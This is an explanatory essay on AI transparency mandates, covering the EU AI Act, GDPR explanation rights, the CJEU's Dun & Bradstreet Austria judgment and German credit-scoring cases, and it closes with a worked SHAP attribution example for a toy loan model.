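# AI transparency mandates: what counts as an adequate explanation, and whether explanation can replace accountability

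## What transparency laws require and what they leave undecided

A transparency mandate is a legal duty to disclose information about an artificial intelligence (AI) system or to explain its decisions. Legislators wrote broad transparency duties into data protection law in the 2010s, and more recently into statutes on AI. As of December 2026, the European Union, California, Colorado, South Korea and Australia have adopted some version of these duties, though several provisions have yet to take effect. Most of the decisions at stake are routine, such as whether a bank lends, an employer shortlists a candidate or a welfare office pays.

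The usual argument for transparency duties is that people cannot challenge a decision without knowing how it was made, and authorities cannot police a system without inspecting it. But the statutes rely on adjectives such as "meaningful", "clear" and "comprehensible", and seldom specify what satisfies them, whose understanding counts, or what must happen after an explanation is given. A bank could tell a refused applicant that its software weighed 400 factors, that her savings were too low, or that the refusal was lawful. It is not obvious which of these explanations the bank owes her, or whether any of them would correct a wrong refusal.

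A model is a mathematical rule that a computer derives from past cases and applies to new ones. Its features are the facts about a case that it takes as input. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose model calculates a score from three features, the applicant's age, income and account balance. The bank lends only to applicants whose score reaches a set threshold. In the example, a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 falls short.

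A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it has too many interacting parts or because its owner keeps it secret. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, puts large neural networks in the first group and contrasts them with logistic regression, a formula that a trained person can read directly. Engineers write a second program to explain a black box. Its explanations may be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the system's behavior across all cases. Several of the legal disputes are about which of the two a statute requires.

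### Four audiences

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the broadest of the current laws. It sets out duties towards four audiences, and the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these duties have little in common. Most of them concern "high-risk" systems, a category that includes the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and dismissal, exam marking, public benefits, life and health insurance pricing, policing, asylum and the courts. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. If a bank buys scoring software, the bank is the deployer and the software company is the provider.

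Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Those people can then obtain an explanation under Article 86.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Providers must also give deployers instructions for use that state, among other things, the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which accuracy may drop and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. Hospitals that use AI to read scans depend on this kind of document far more than on explanations of individual outputs.

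Regulators and courts need records. A provider must draw up technical documentation before the system reaches the market (Article 11) and keep it at the authorities' disposal for ten years (Article 18). The system must be able to log events automatically, and the provider must keep any logs it controls, generally for at least six months (Articles 12 and 19). An authority that makes a reasoned request can see these records but must keep them confidential (Article 21). A claimant in court has no equivalent right under these articles and must rely on ordinary rules of evidence and disclosure.

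Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in a public EU database, and some laws outside the Act's high-risk chapter require AI developers to publish safety reports.

Information that is useful to one audience can be nearly useless to another. If a scoring model wrongly refuses 9% of younger applicants and 4% of older ones, a regulator has reason to open an investigation, but a young applicant learns only that her refusal might be one of the mistakes. A letter telling her that her savings were too low may help her but be of no use to the regulator. A company can therefore comply fully with three of the four duties and still leave the fourth audience without the information it needs, so asking whether a system is transparent is of little use without specifying the audience.

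### Explanation, justification and accountability

A tenant moves out and her landlord keeps £200 of the deposit. When she asks why, he replies that the inventory clerk reported a stain on the carpet, and that he deducts £200 for every reported stain. His reply is an explanation, an account of how the deduction came about. Even if it is true and complete, it does not show that he was entitled to the money. The stain may have been there when she moved in, or the contract may allow him only the cost of cleaning, which was £40. A justification would be an account of why the deduction was right or permitted, and the landlord may not have one.

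The landlord is accountable only if he must answer to somebody, such as an adjudicator who can demand the photographs from the day the tenant moved in, rule on the dispute and order repayment. Frank replies are not enough if the tenant can only write to him again. She may also win without any explanation, if the landlord fails to produce the photographs and the adjudicator orders him to pay.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens required only that a penalty be possible, not that one follow every time. He also held that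 openness alone is not enough for accountability, because a government can publish everything without any particular body scrutinising it.

The four audiences meet this definition to very different degrees. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator under the AI Act, comes close to being a full forum because it can question the provider, judge whether the system complies, and order its correction or withdrawal. The person affected receives little more than information. Article 85 allows her to complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the article does not oblige it to decide her case. The Act also sets no fixed fine for refusing to explain. Article 99(4), which sets the EU-wide ceiling on fines for breaches of listed duties, does not list Article 86, so any penalty depends on what each Member State enacts. She can go to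 court, where the explanation may be useful evidence, but the forum is then the court, whose power does not come from the explanation.

Górski bases his argument on the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (what supports it). A technical explanation of a credit score belongs to the context of discovery. In one of his examples, a lender tells an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. This explanation might be accurate, and its main use to the applicant might be as evidence of age discrimination. He concludes that the right to explanation in consumer credit should include a legal justification, since otherwise lenders can comply formally while their customers remain unable to act.

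That right would serve consumers better, but it is a strained reading of the current texts. The EU provisions refer to the logic of the processing, the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, and none of them expressly requires a lender to show that its decision was lawful. Górski's case rests on doctrinal analysis and experience of building explainable systems, and is strongest as a criticism of what the drafters left out.

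### Why this rather than that

Philosophy of science offers a further reason to doubt that a decision has a single explanation to disclose. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the question is incomplete until we know which alternatives the questioner has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam rather than Eve, why the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than leaving it alone. A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. The questioner's purpose also determines which kinds of reason are relevant.

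Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this account is far too permissive. If context alone settles what is relevant, without any limits, then almost any truth can explain any other. Peter Lipton's work on contrastive explanation offers one way to tighten the account. He argued that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a causal difference, which is something in the history of the event that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. In his standard example, Jones's syphilis explains why he developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, rather than Smith, who never had syphilis, but it doesn't explain why Jones developed paresis when most people with untreated syphilis do not.

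The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for his own field in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He found that people typically want to know why one thing happened instead of another, that they select one or two causes from many, and that they adapt an explanation to the person receiving it. He complained that AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is.

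The refused borrower can ask at least three contrastive questions: why the bank refused her rather than accepted her, why it refused her and not a colleague who earns the same, and why it refused her outright rather than offering a smaller loan. The answer to the first may be her savings, to the second a missed payment, and to the third a company policy that has nothing to do with the model. A regulator may have a different question, such as why the bank refuses more women than men, which no list of facts about one applicant will answer. The statutes do not specify which contrast an explanation must address, so in practice the party that writes the explanation chooses. This makes Kitcher and Salmon's objection a practical concern, because a bank that can choose the question can always find one that it can answer truthfully and comfortably.

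### The laws and their dates

| Law | Applies from | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | 25 May 2018 | Information about the logic of automated decisions; human intervention and a right to contest |
| AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Instructions from provider to deployer |
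| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper | Explanation from deployer to the person affected |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | 20 November 2026 | Explanation of an automated credit assessment; human review |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Notice of AI use; explanation of the main criteria behind high-impact results, as far as technically feasible |
| Australia, Privacy Act amendments | 10 December 2026 | Description of automated decisions in an organisation's privacy policy |
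| California, privacy regulations on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using the technology | Notice before use, an opt-out with exceptions, and information on request about logic and outcome |
| Colorado, successor to the 2024 AI act | Replaces an act due to start on 30 June 2026 | Duties on automated decisions about consumers |

The GDPR came first and remains the most important of these laws for individuals. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, and about its significance and expected consequences for them. Article 22 also generally protects people from decisions based "solely" on automated processing that change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can obtain human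 intervention, express a view and contest the result. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble, and scholars argued for years over whether the binding articles contain a right to one. The EU Court of Justice took up the question in 2025, in a case about a refused phone contract.

The word "solely" considerably narrows Article 22. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 applies only if the employee merely rubber-stamps the recommendation. Later drafters saw this problem and covered more decisions. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a system, whether or not a human is involved. California's regulators chose a middle course, covering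 technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Australia's duty covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to a decision, but the organisation only has to describe in its privacy policy the kinds of decisions and personal information involved, and does not have to explain individual decisions to anyone.

Transparency law in the United States is still unsettled. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, would have required deployers to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where feasible. The legislature postponed the act and then replaced it.

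EU rules on explanation overlap in consumer credit. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive lets a borrower whose lender uses automated processing obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. She can also state her own view and request a review. Górski concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 86(3) limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues, however, use a loan applicant as their example of someone who may have rights under Article 86 "under certain circumstances". The exclusion in Article 86(3) applies only "to the extent" that the right exists elsewhere, which favours a position between the two. The directive probably displaces most of Article 86 for ordinary consumer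 loans, but Article 86 may still apply to loans outside the directive's scope, such as mortgages.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

The right applies only to decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure systems, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. Exceptions in other EU or national law can restrict the right. The article sets no deadline, format or test of accuracy for the explanation, and it gives no right to have the decision changed.

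The starting date for this right was simple in 2025, when Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers in a guide that they would have it from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the high-risk rules. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to demonstrate compliance were not ready.

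Under the wording of the amended Article 113, the postponement does not cover Article 86. The Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where Article 113 sets a different date. For Annex III systems, it sets 2 December 2027 for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX, and no exception mentions it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* likewise treats the general date as unchanged for provisions without their own date, and *Article 86* in the online edition of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026.

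The right exists on paper, but whether anyone can use it is much more doubtful. The main obstacle is Article 111(2), which covers systems already in use. As amended, it applies "this Regulation" to operators of high-risk systems that reached the market before the application date of Chapter III only if the design changes significantly from that date. The exemption covers the whole Regulation, not only Chapter III, and the Act's definition of "operator" includes deployers. If the relevant date is 2 December 2027, any Annex III system on which a deployer bases a decision before that day necessarily counts as an older system, and its deployer falls outside Article 86. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also ties the exemption to the postponed dates.

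Several provisions related to Article 86 are in the postponed part. They include the Article 26(11) notice telling a person that an AI system was involved, the Article 13 instructions from which a deployer might learn what to tell that person, and even the Article 6 rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk.

The better reading is that Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but has little or no practical effect before 2 December 2027, because Article 111(2) exempts operators from "this Regulation" without qualification. A respectable argument against this reading relies on recital 39, which describes the grace period as giving providers time and letting them keep selling existing products without new certification. This suggests that the grace period covers product requirements and not a deployer's duty to explain its own decision, but the operative text outranks the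 recital. The reference point in Article 111(2) is also less clear than it should be, because Chapter III has more than one application date and its Section 4 has applied since August 2025.

Some systems will remain exempt after that day. A private lender could go on using a scoring model first marketed in 2026, and even install new copies of it, without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 until the design changes significantly. The Act defines "substantial modification" but not "significant changes" in design, so it is unclear whether retraining a model on fresh data, which lenders do routinely, would end the exemption. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends no later than 2 August 2030. In the meantime, people in the EU who want reasons for an automated decision have to rely mainly on the GDPR and, for consumer loans, on a directive that began to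 apply in November 2026.

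## A refused phone contract in Vienna: what the person affected is owed

The leading case on what the GDPR gives people affected by automated decisions began with a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. An operator refused to enter into or extend the contract with a woman called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit ratings. The case reached the EU Court of Justice (CJEU), whose judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), recounts the preceding years of litigation.

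CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. It had given her only a score, which suggested very good credit, and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the court held that the company had infringed Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, because CK could not understand from this reply how it had arrived at the score and it had not properly explained why it could say no more.

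The ruling became final, but CK still received nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had supplied no new information since the ruling. CK then went to the Administrative Court of Vienna. That court had to specify exactly what the company must hand over, so it appointed an expert, who considered four items necessary:

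- the personal data that the company had processed to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

Suppose the formula adds up points, and everyone aged 30 to 39 gets 12 points for age. A 34-year-old who has the formula, the age bands and her own points can redo the sum, but she can't tell whether the company used that formula at the time or made it up afterwards to give the right total. The expert therefore wanted the company to add a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. A formula invented for one person would probably not fit the others. But such a list might expose other people's data.

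The Vienna court wanted this check because it saw clear signs that the company's information was false. A person with very good credit should not fail an assessment for a €10 contract. The court also thought the right of access would be useless if companies could answer with incorrect information. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU what "meaningful information about the logic involved" must contain, and whether the recipient must be able to verify it.

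### The dispute over whether the right existed

The scholarly dispute over recital 71 began in 2017, when Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. The legislators had considered putting a right to an explanation of individual decisions in the binding text, but left it in the recital. Article 15(1)(h) also repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which cover the notices a company gives when it obtains someone's data, usually before there is any decision to explain. Wachter and her co-authors concluded that the shared wording must refer to how a system works in general, and that people had only a "right to be informed".

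Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that the important word was "meaningful". They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and must at least enable her to use her other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because anyone who fully understands a deterministic system and knows the inputs can work out the result. That is true in principle, but it would hardly help a layperson facing a model with hundreds of inputs.

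National practice was mixed. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2025), by Metikoš and Ausloos, collects decisions by courts and data protection authorities across the EU. Górski, who draws on their work, reports that courts generally did not require companies to disclose enough for people to recalculate their own scores. In another case, for example, Austria's Federal Administrative Court had accepted that a company need only disclose the weights its system applies to everyone.

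CK's claim also depended on what counts as a "decision". The right to information about logic is tied to automated decisions under Article 22, and a credit agency can say that it only supplies a score to a bank or phone company, which then decides. The CJEU rejected this defence on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. According to cep's *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, the court held that calculating a score is itself a decision if the granting of credit depends decisively on it in practice. The court's reason was a gap in protection, which Blasek (2025) identifies as a problem of three-party arrangements. The bank refuses the credit but does not know how the agency calculated the score. Without the ruling, the agency could have denied making any decision, and the borrower could have been left without an explanation from either company.

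The SCHUFA judgment settled who owes the information but not what it must contain. When the CJEU asked the Vienna court whether it still needed an answer, the Vienna court said yes.

### How the Court reached a right to an explanation

The CJEU began with the wording, which differs between the GDPR's equally authentic language versions. The information must be "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese texts, "relevant" in the Romanian, and "significant" in the Spanish and Polish. The German and English words can mean both intelligible and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It did the same with "logic", where the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles". Article 12 also requires a company to communicate all this in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

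The Court relied most on the purpose of the right. In general, people have access to their data so that they can check that it is correct and that companies process it lawfully. The Court held in paragraph 55 that when a machine alone has made a decision, the main purpose of the information is to let the person express her point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). These rights would not fully protect people who could not understand the reasons for a decision before contesting it (paragraph 56). The Court therefore found in paragraph 57 "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Under paragraph 58, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the specific result.

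This is close to the position of Selbst and Powles. The Court used the non-binding recital to interpret the binding article. Wachter and her co-authors had thought the article's wording and history ruled this out. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article mainly about the AI Act, still takes the opposing view, describing Articles 13 to 15 as giving rights to information but no substantive right to a detailed explanation. After paragraph 57, that description is hard to defend for Article 15, though how much detail a person can demand remains open to argument.

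The Court then held that a company does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). The company also cannot refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated to explain (paragraph 61). A company that chooses a black box is responsible for explaining it, and the GDPR does not exempt the company if it cannot.

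In paragraph 62, the Court suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For example, the company might tell CK that her score would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Such a statement is short, needs no mathematics and keeps the formula secret. However, the Court only said that the Vienna court "could" accept it, and did not say which changes a company must report when several would have altered the result.

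The purpose the Court identified is in some tension with the content it required. In paragraph 61, the Court says that the explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used. If that sentence is read alone, the "equal weighting" reply could almost satisfy it once the factors were named. But knowing that a company used her age and address would hardly help CK to contest anything. She would need to know which of them lowered her score, and roughly by how much. Paragraph 58 supports this stricter reading because it ties the explanation to a specific result and to the person's ability to exercise her rights.

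### Knowing whether the account is true

The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can determine that it is accurate. The CJEU combined this question with two others into a single question about what the company must explain, and never answered the original one.

It came closest in paragraphs 63 to 65. CK can use the general right of access to her data to check that the company has her correct date of birth or address. If the company sent the operator a different profile from the one it showed her, she can demand a copy of the profile it sent. If the two results differ, the company must also explain the difference and describe how it reached the result that the operator relied on. All of this would help CK, whose strongest evidence was the contradiction between a good score and a refusal. Someone given a false explanation that was consistent with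 her refusal would not have that evidence.

The words "actually applied" require a company to tell the truth, but the Court gave the recipient no way to check whether it has. The expert's list would have provided one. Its central item was the formula, which the Court considered too complex to count as an explanation by itself. A layperson may need one document to understand the decision and another to check it. The judgment doesn't prohibit a national court from ordering both, since the Court ruled only that the "mere" communication of a formula is not enough. But the Court also cited with approval official guidelines that don't necessarily require a company to disclose its full algorithm, and most courts will probably read the judgment as making the formula unnecessary.

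Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Even an honest company can give an unfaithful explanation if it relies on a second program to explain a black box. In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product liability and the duty of company directors to check the plausibility of advice. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements, especially on correctness. A company could thus send CK a clear and sincere letter describing a procedure its model did not follow.

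A public authority can go further than CK can. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain from a company all the information they need for their work. An authority could run the formula on CK's data and compare the result with the score the operator received. This is probably the best available answer to the Vienna court's question, but the authority must have the staff and be willing to do it. CK's experience is not encouraging, since the body responsible for enforcing a final judgment in her favour accepted that the company had done enough.

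### Secrets that only a judge sees

The trade-secret argument had protected credit agencies for years. In Germany, as Blasek notes, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that an agency may keep its formula, weightings and comparison groups secret. Austrian law went further and generally denied people the right to access their data where this would endanger a business or trade secret.

EU law defines a trade secret as secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. A scoring formula can easily meet this definition. Under the GDPR, access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead to a refusal of all information. The CJEU requires a company that considers some of the information secret to give it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in the particular case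 and decides how much the person may see. Because this weighing must be done case by case, the Court held that EU law precludes the Austrian rule, which fixed the outcome in advance.

This takes the final decision about secrecy away from the company. It also means a judge may know why a company refused CK when CK does not. The Vienna court had foreseen this and asked which rights she would keep in such a procedure. The CJEU gave no separate answer and referred only to its earlier case law, under which a court may authorise full or partial disclosure to the other party as far as that party's right to an effective remedy requires.

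Whether she can contest a decision on such terms depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the model marked CK down for her postcode, and a judge ruled that the postcode's role was secret. The judge could confirm that the company had described its model truthfully, but would not know that CK had moved away two years earlier or that the company had confused her with a neighbour. Only CK could point out such errors, and she would need to know that the postcode mattered, so a judge's inspection cannot replace telling her.

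The position is different if the error lies in the model, for example if the company has given postcodes far more weight than its statistics on defaults support. CK could do little with the coefficients herself. An expert working for the court might find the problem, but no one with access to the formula would be arguing her side. The EU's trade secrets directive offers a possible solution. When a court restricts access to documents in trade-secret litigation, it must still give access to at least one person from each party and to that party's lawyers. The directive does not require this for GDPR requests, but a national court could adopt something similar and let CK's own expert see the formula under a duty of confidence.

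The CJEU dealt with a harsher version of this problem in *ZZ* (2013), where the United Kingdom had refused entry to an EU citizen on the basis of secret intelligence. The Court held that he must at least learn the essence of the grounds against him, even if the evidence stayed secret. If national security cannot justify withholding the essence of the grounds, it is hard to see how a credit agency's competitive advantage could. *ZZ* concerned a state's decision about free movement, so it does not bind a court dealing with a credit score. But it does support a sensible division: a company may keep its exact coefficients secret but must disclose the factors that counted against the person.

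### What courts have required since

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority sent the trade association for financial service providers a circular announcing a high standard (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It said that a general description of scoring methods would probably not be enough and that the information had to address the individual's own case. Companies that invoke trade secrecy may have to submit the secret to the authority, and those that fail to inform people or to cooperate risk a fine.

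The most detailed application so far is a German case reported in PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. In July 2018 a person with no negative payment entries applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. SCHUFA then supplied a general list of the types of data it uses, which the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse found sufficient in 2020.

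The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden disagreed on 19 November 2025. It held that SCHUFA must identify the data it actually used, rank the factors by their influence on the score, and explain how changes in the data would alter the result. SCHUFA must also explain why these kinds of data predict repayment, whether neighbourhood information affected the score, and why a score of almost 86% counts as high risk. It may keep its formula and comparison groups secret. The court ordered the commissioner to act against SCHUFA but left the choice of measures to him, and it allowed an appeal.

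This goes well beyond the CJEU's minimum and would help a refused borrower contest the decision, but a borrower who sees a ranking without the formula cannot verify it and has to trust it. In April 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score that might solve this problem, with twelve criteria in place of more than 250 possible factors and published points for each, so that consumers can calculate their own results. With a model this simple, the formula is the intelligible explanation, and the conflict between understanding an explanation and testing it largely disappears. But the refused borrower in Wiesbaden had received a special score made for one TeamBank product, which consumers cannot check by recalculating the standard score. CK's difficulty also began with a difference between the score she saw and the profile behind the refusal.

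Other German courts have disagreed about the scope of the duty to explain and whether trade secrecy limits it. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, held that an agency must explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy does not prevent this. It also thought that a person may claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque processing causes. Less than a month earlier, LG München II (2025), another Bavarian regional court, had dismissed a similar claim. It found no automated decision and therefore no duty to explain, and it also accepted the agency's reliance on secrecy.

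Much now depends on how a claimant proves that a score was decisive. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* finds that the first courts to consider this were generally generous to claimants. The regional court in Bamberg, for instance, inferred from the score's commercial use and from letters by banks that the score was clearly decisive. The higher regional court in Munich was stricter, holding in OLG München (2025) that a claim for an order against automated scoring fails unless the claimant shows that a decision rested mainly on the score.

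Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) has also taken the strict view. The case concerned a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The lower court had found that a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, and that scores were a decisive factor in how such companies treated customers. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside on 11 June 2026 because nobody had established that the company had made a concrete decision about him, and the mere possibility of a harmful decision does not trigger the right to an explanation.

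CK would pass this test, since the operator refused her because of the assessment. Others will find it harder. An online shop may respond to a customer's poor score by not showing her the option of paying by invoice. She may never learn that there was a decision, but she has to show that there was one before the credit agency must explain anything to her. The strict reading follows the text of Article 15(1)(h), which refers to automated decision-making under Article 22, but it leaves out people who were never told that a decision had been made about them.

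On the same day, the court also narrowed the general right of access that the CJEU had recommended for checking data. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, a man had demanded the statistics that an agency combined with his age and place of residence to calculate his score. The court held that such general statistics are not personal data, even though the score calculated from them is. It left open whether an agency must disclose them as part of the logic of a decision. If agencies don't have to, people will be unable to find out what an agency assumes about others their age, even though they can check that it recorded their own age correctly.

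Enforcement has occasionally gone beyond requiring an explanation. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority dealt with a complaint from someone who had applied online to an energy supplier. It prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on the complainant's score for automated decisions without their consent. Such a ban rests on Article 22 itself and can protect someone who never receives a satisfactory explanation. The law may change again. Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, noted a further reference to the CJEU on automated credit scoring, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

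### Whether a legal justification would serve her better

Even the Wiesbaden explanation mostly describes causes, which Górski considers too little for a consumer. He argues that engineers developed explanation methods to find faults in their own models, not to inform customers. He wants lenders to give a legal justification, an approach he calls "justifiable AI". It would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them with an argument that the customer and a supervisory body can examine.

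Górski compares this to a court judgment. We expect a judge to give reasons based on law and evidence, not to describe which neurons fired while she was thinking about a case. When she relies on an expert witness, she cannot just write that the expert decided the matter. He concludes that a bank that buys a credit score should similarly not be able to justify its decision by citing the score alone.

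Evidence supports his complaint about technical explanations. In his own earlier research, lawyers who saw passages with the influential fragments highlighted were unsure what to make of them. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, questioned legal experts and practitioners about technical explanations in a credit case, and the participants found them hard to understand and lacking in information. If lawyers struggle with such explanations, a customer refused a phone contract is unlikely to do better. These findings count against raw technical output, which the CJEU has also ruled out, but they do not show that a plain account of causes is useless.

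A justification also needs a rule to measure the decision against, and consumer credit has one. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess borrowers on relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A lender that marked a borrower down for her address would have to argue that the address meets this description, and it might well fail. A phone operator has much more freedom to choose its customers. It could tell CK that no law obliges it to contract with her, which might be a good justification in contract law but would leave her no better off. The credit agency would still have to justify its use of her data under data protection law, so Górski's standard would give her something, but much less than it gives a borrower.

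The comparison with judges also has a weakness. An appeal court can assess a judge's written reasons on their merits, regardless of what she was thinking, because the reasons are supposed to support the result on their own. A credit refusal based on a statistical prediction usually has no such independent support. If the model actually relied on age, a letter citing the applicant's modest savings is a pretext, and discrimination law is concerned with whether age played a part. Finding that out requires knowing what caused the score. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. He acknowledges that such models can state falsehoods convincingly. A lender that used one without a reliable account of what caused the score could produce a respectable legal argument for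 any refusal.

*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic than Górski, arguing that explanation rights offer false reassurance because legal and machine reasoning do not match. If that is right, the mismatch is a problem for justifications too, because a lender that cannot translate its model's behaviour into legal terms cannot honestly justify a decision that rests on the model. The lender could still replace the model with a simpler one or have a person decide the case afresh.

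Górski is therefore right that causes are not enough, but his claim that only a justification serves the borrower is too strong. The Wiesbaden court took a more useful approach by asking SCHUFA both which data lowered the score and why such data is relevant to repayment. CK needed the first answer before she could use the second. Until she knew which profile the operator had relied on and what had lowered it, she could have received a sound justification of the "equal weighting" of her data that had nothing to do with why she was refused.

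## One loan refusal, several explanations: when a true explanation informs

CK spent years trying to get a truthful explanation of why she was refused. Even a lender that gives one willingly has to decide how much of the refusal to attribute to each of several facts, and there is more than one correct way to do that. This is easiest to see with an invented bank whose model is small enough to work out by hand.

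The bank looks at two facts about an applicant. A is 1 if she has spent five years in the same job and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if she has no missed payments and 0 otherwise. Her score is 2A + B + 6AB, and the bank lends if the score reaches 6. The last term adds six points if she meets both conditions.

| Applicant has | Score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | Refused |
| No missed payments only | 1 | Refused |
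| Five years in the job only | 2 | Refused |
| Both | 9 | Approved |

The borrower in this example has neither and scores 0. This bank could send her the table, but commercial models may use hundreds of facts, so lenders need some kind of summary.

### Two correct answers

The most popular summary is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It is a feature attribution method, which means it assigns each input a share of the output. It uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from a comparison score and swaps in the borrower's facts one at a time, recording how much the score changes each time. The order affects the result, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

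The comparison is an approved applicant who scores 9. Replacing that applicant's job history with the borrower's first lowers the score by 8, and then replacing the payment record lowers it by 1. In the opposite order, the payment record lowers it by 7 and the job history by 2. The attributions are the averages over the two orders, −5 for job history and −4 for payment record. They account for the whole gap of 9, and the bank would name her short time in the job as the main reason.

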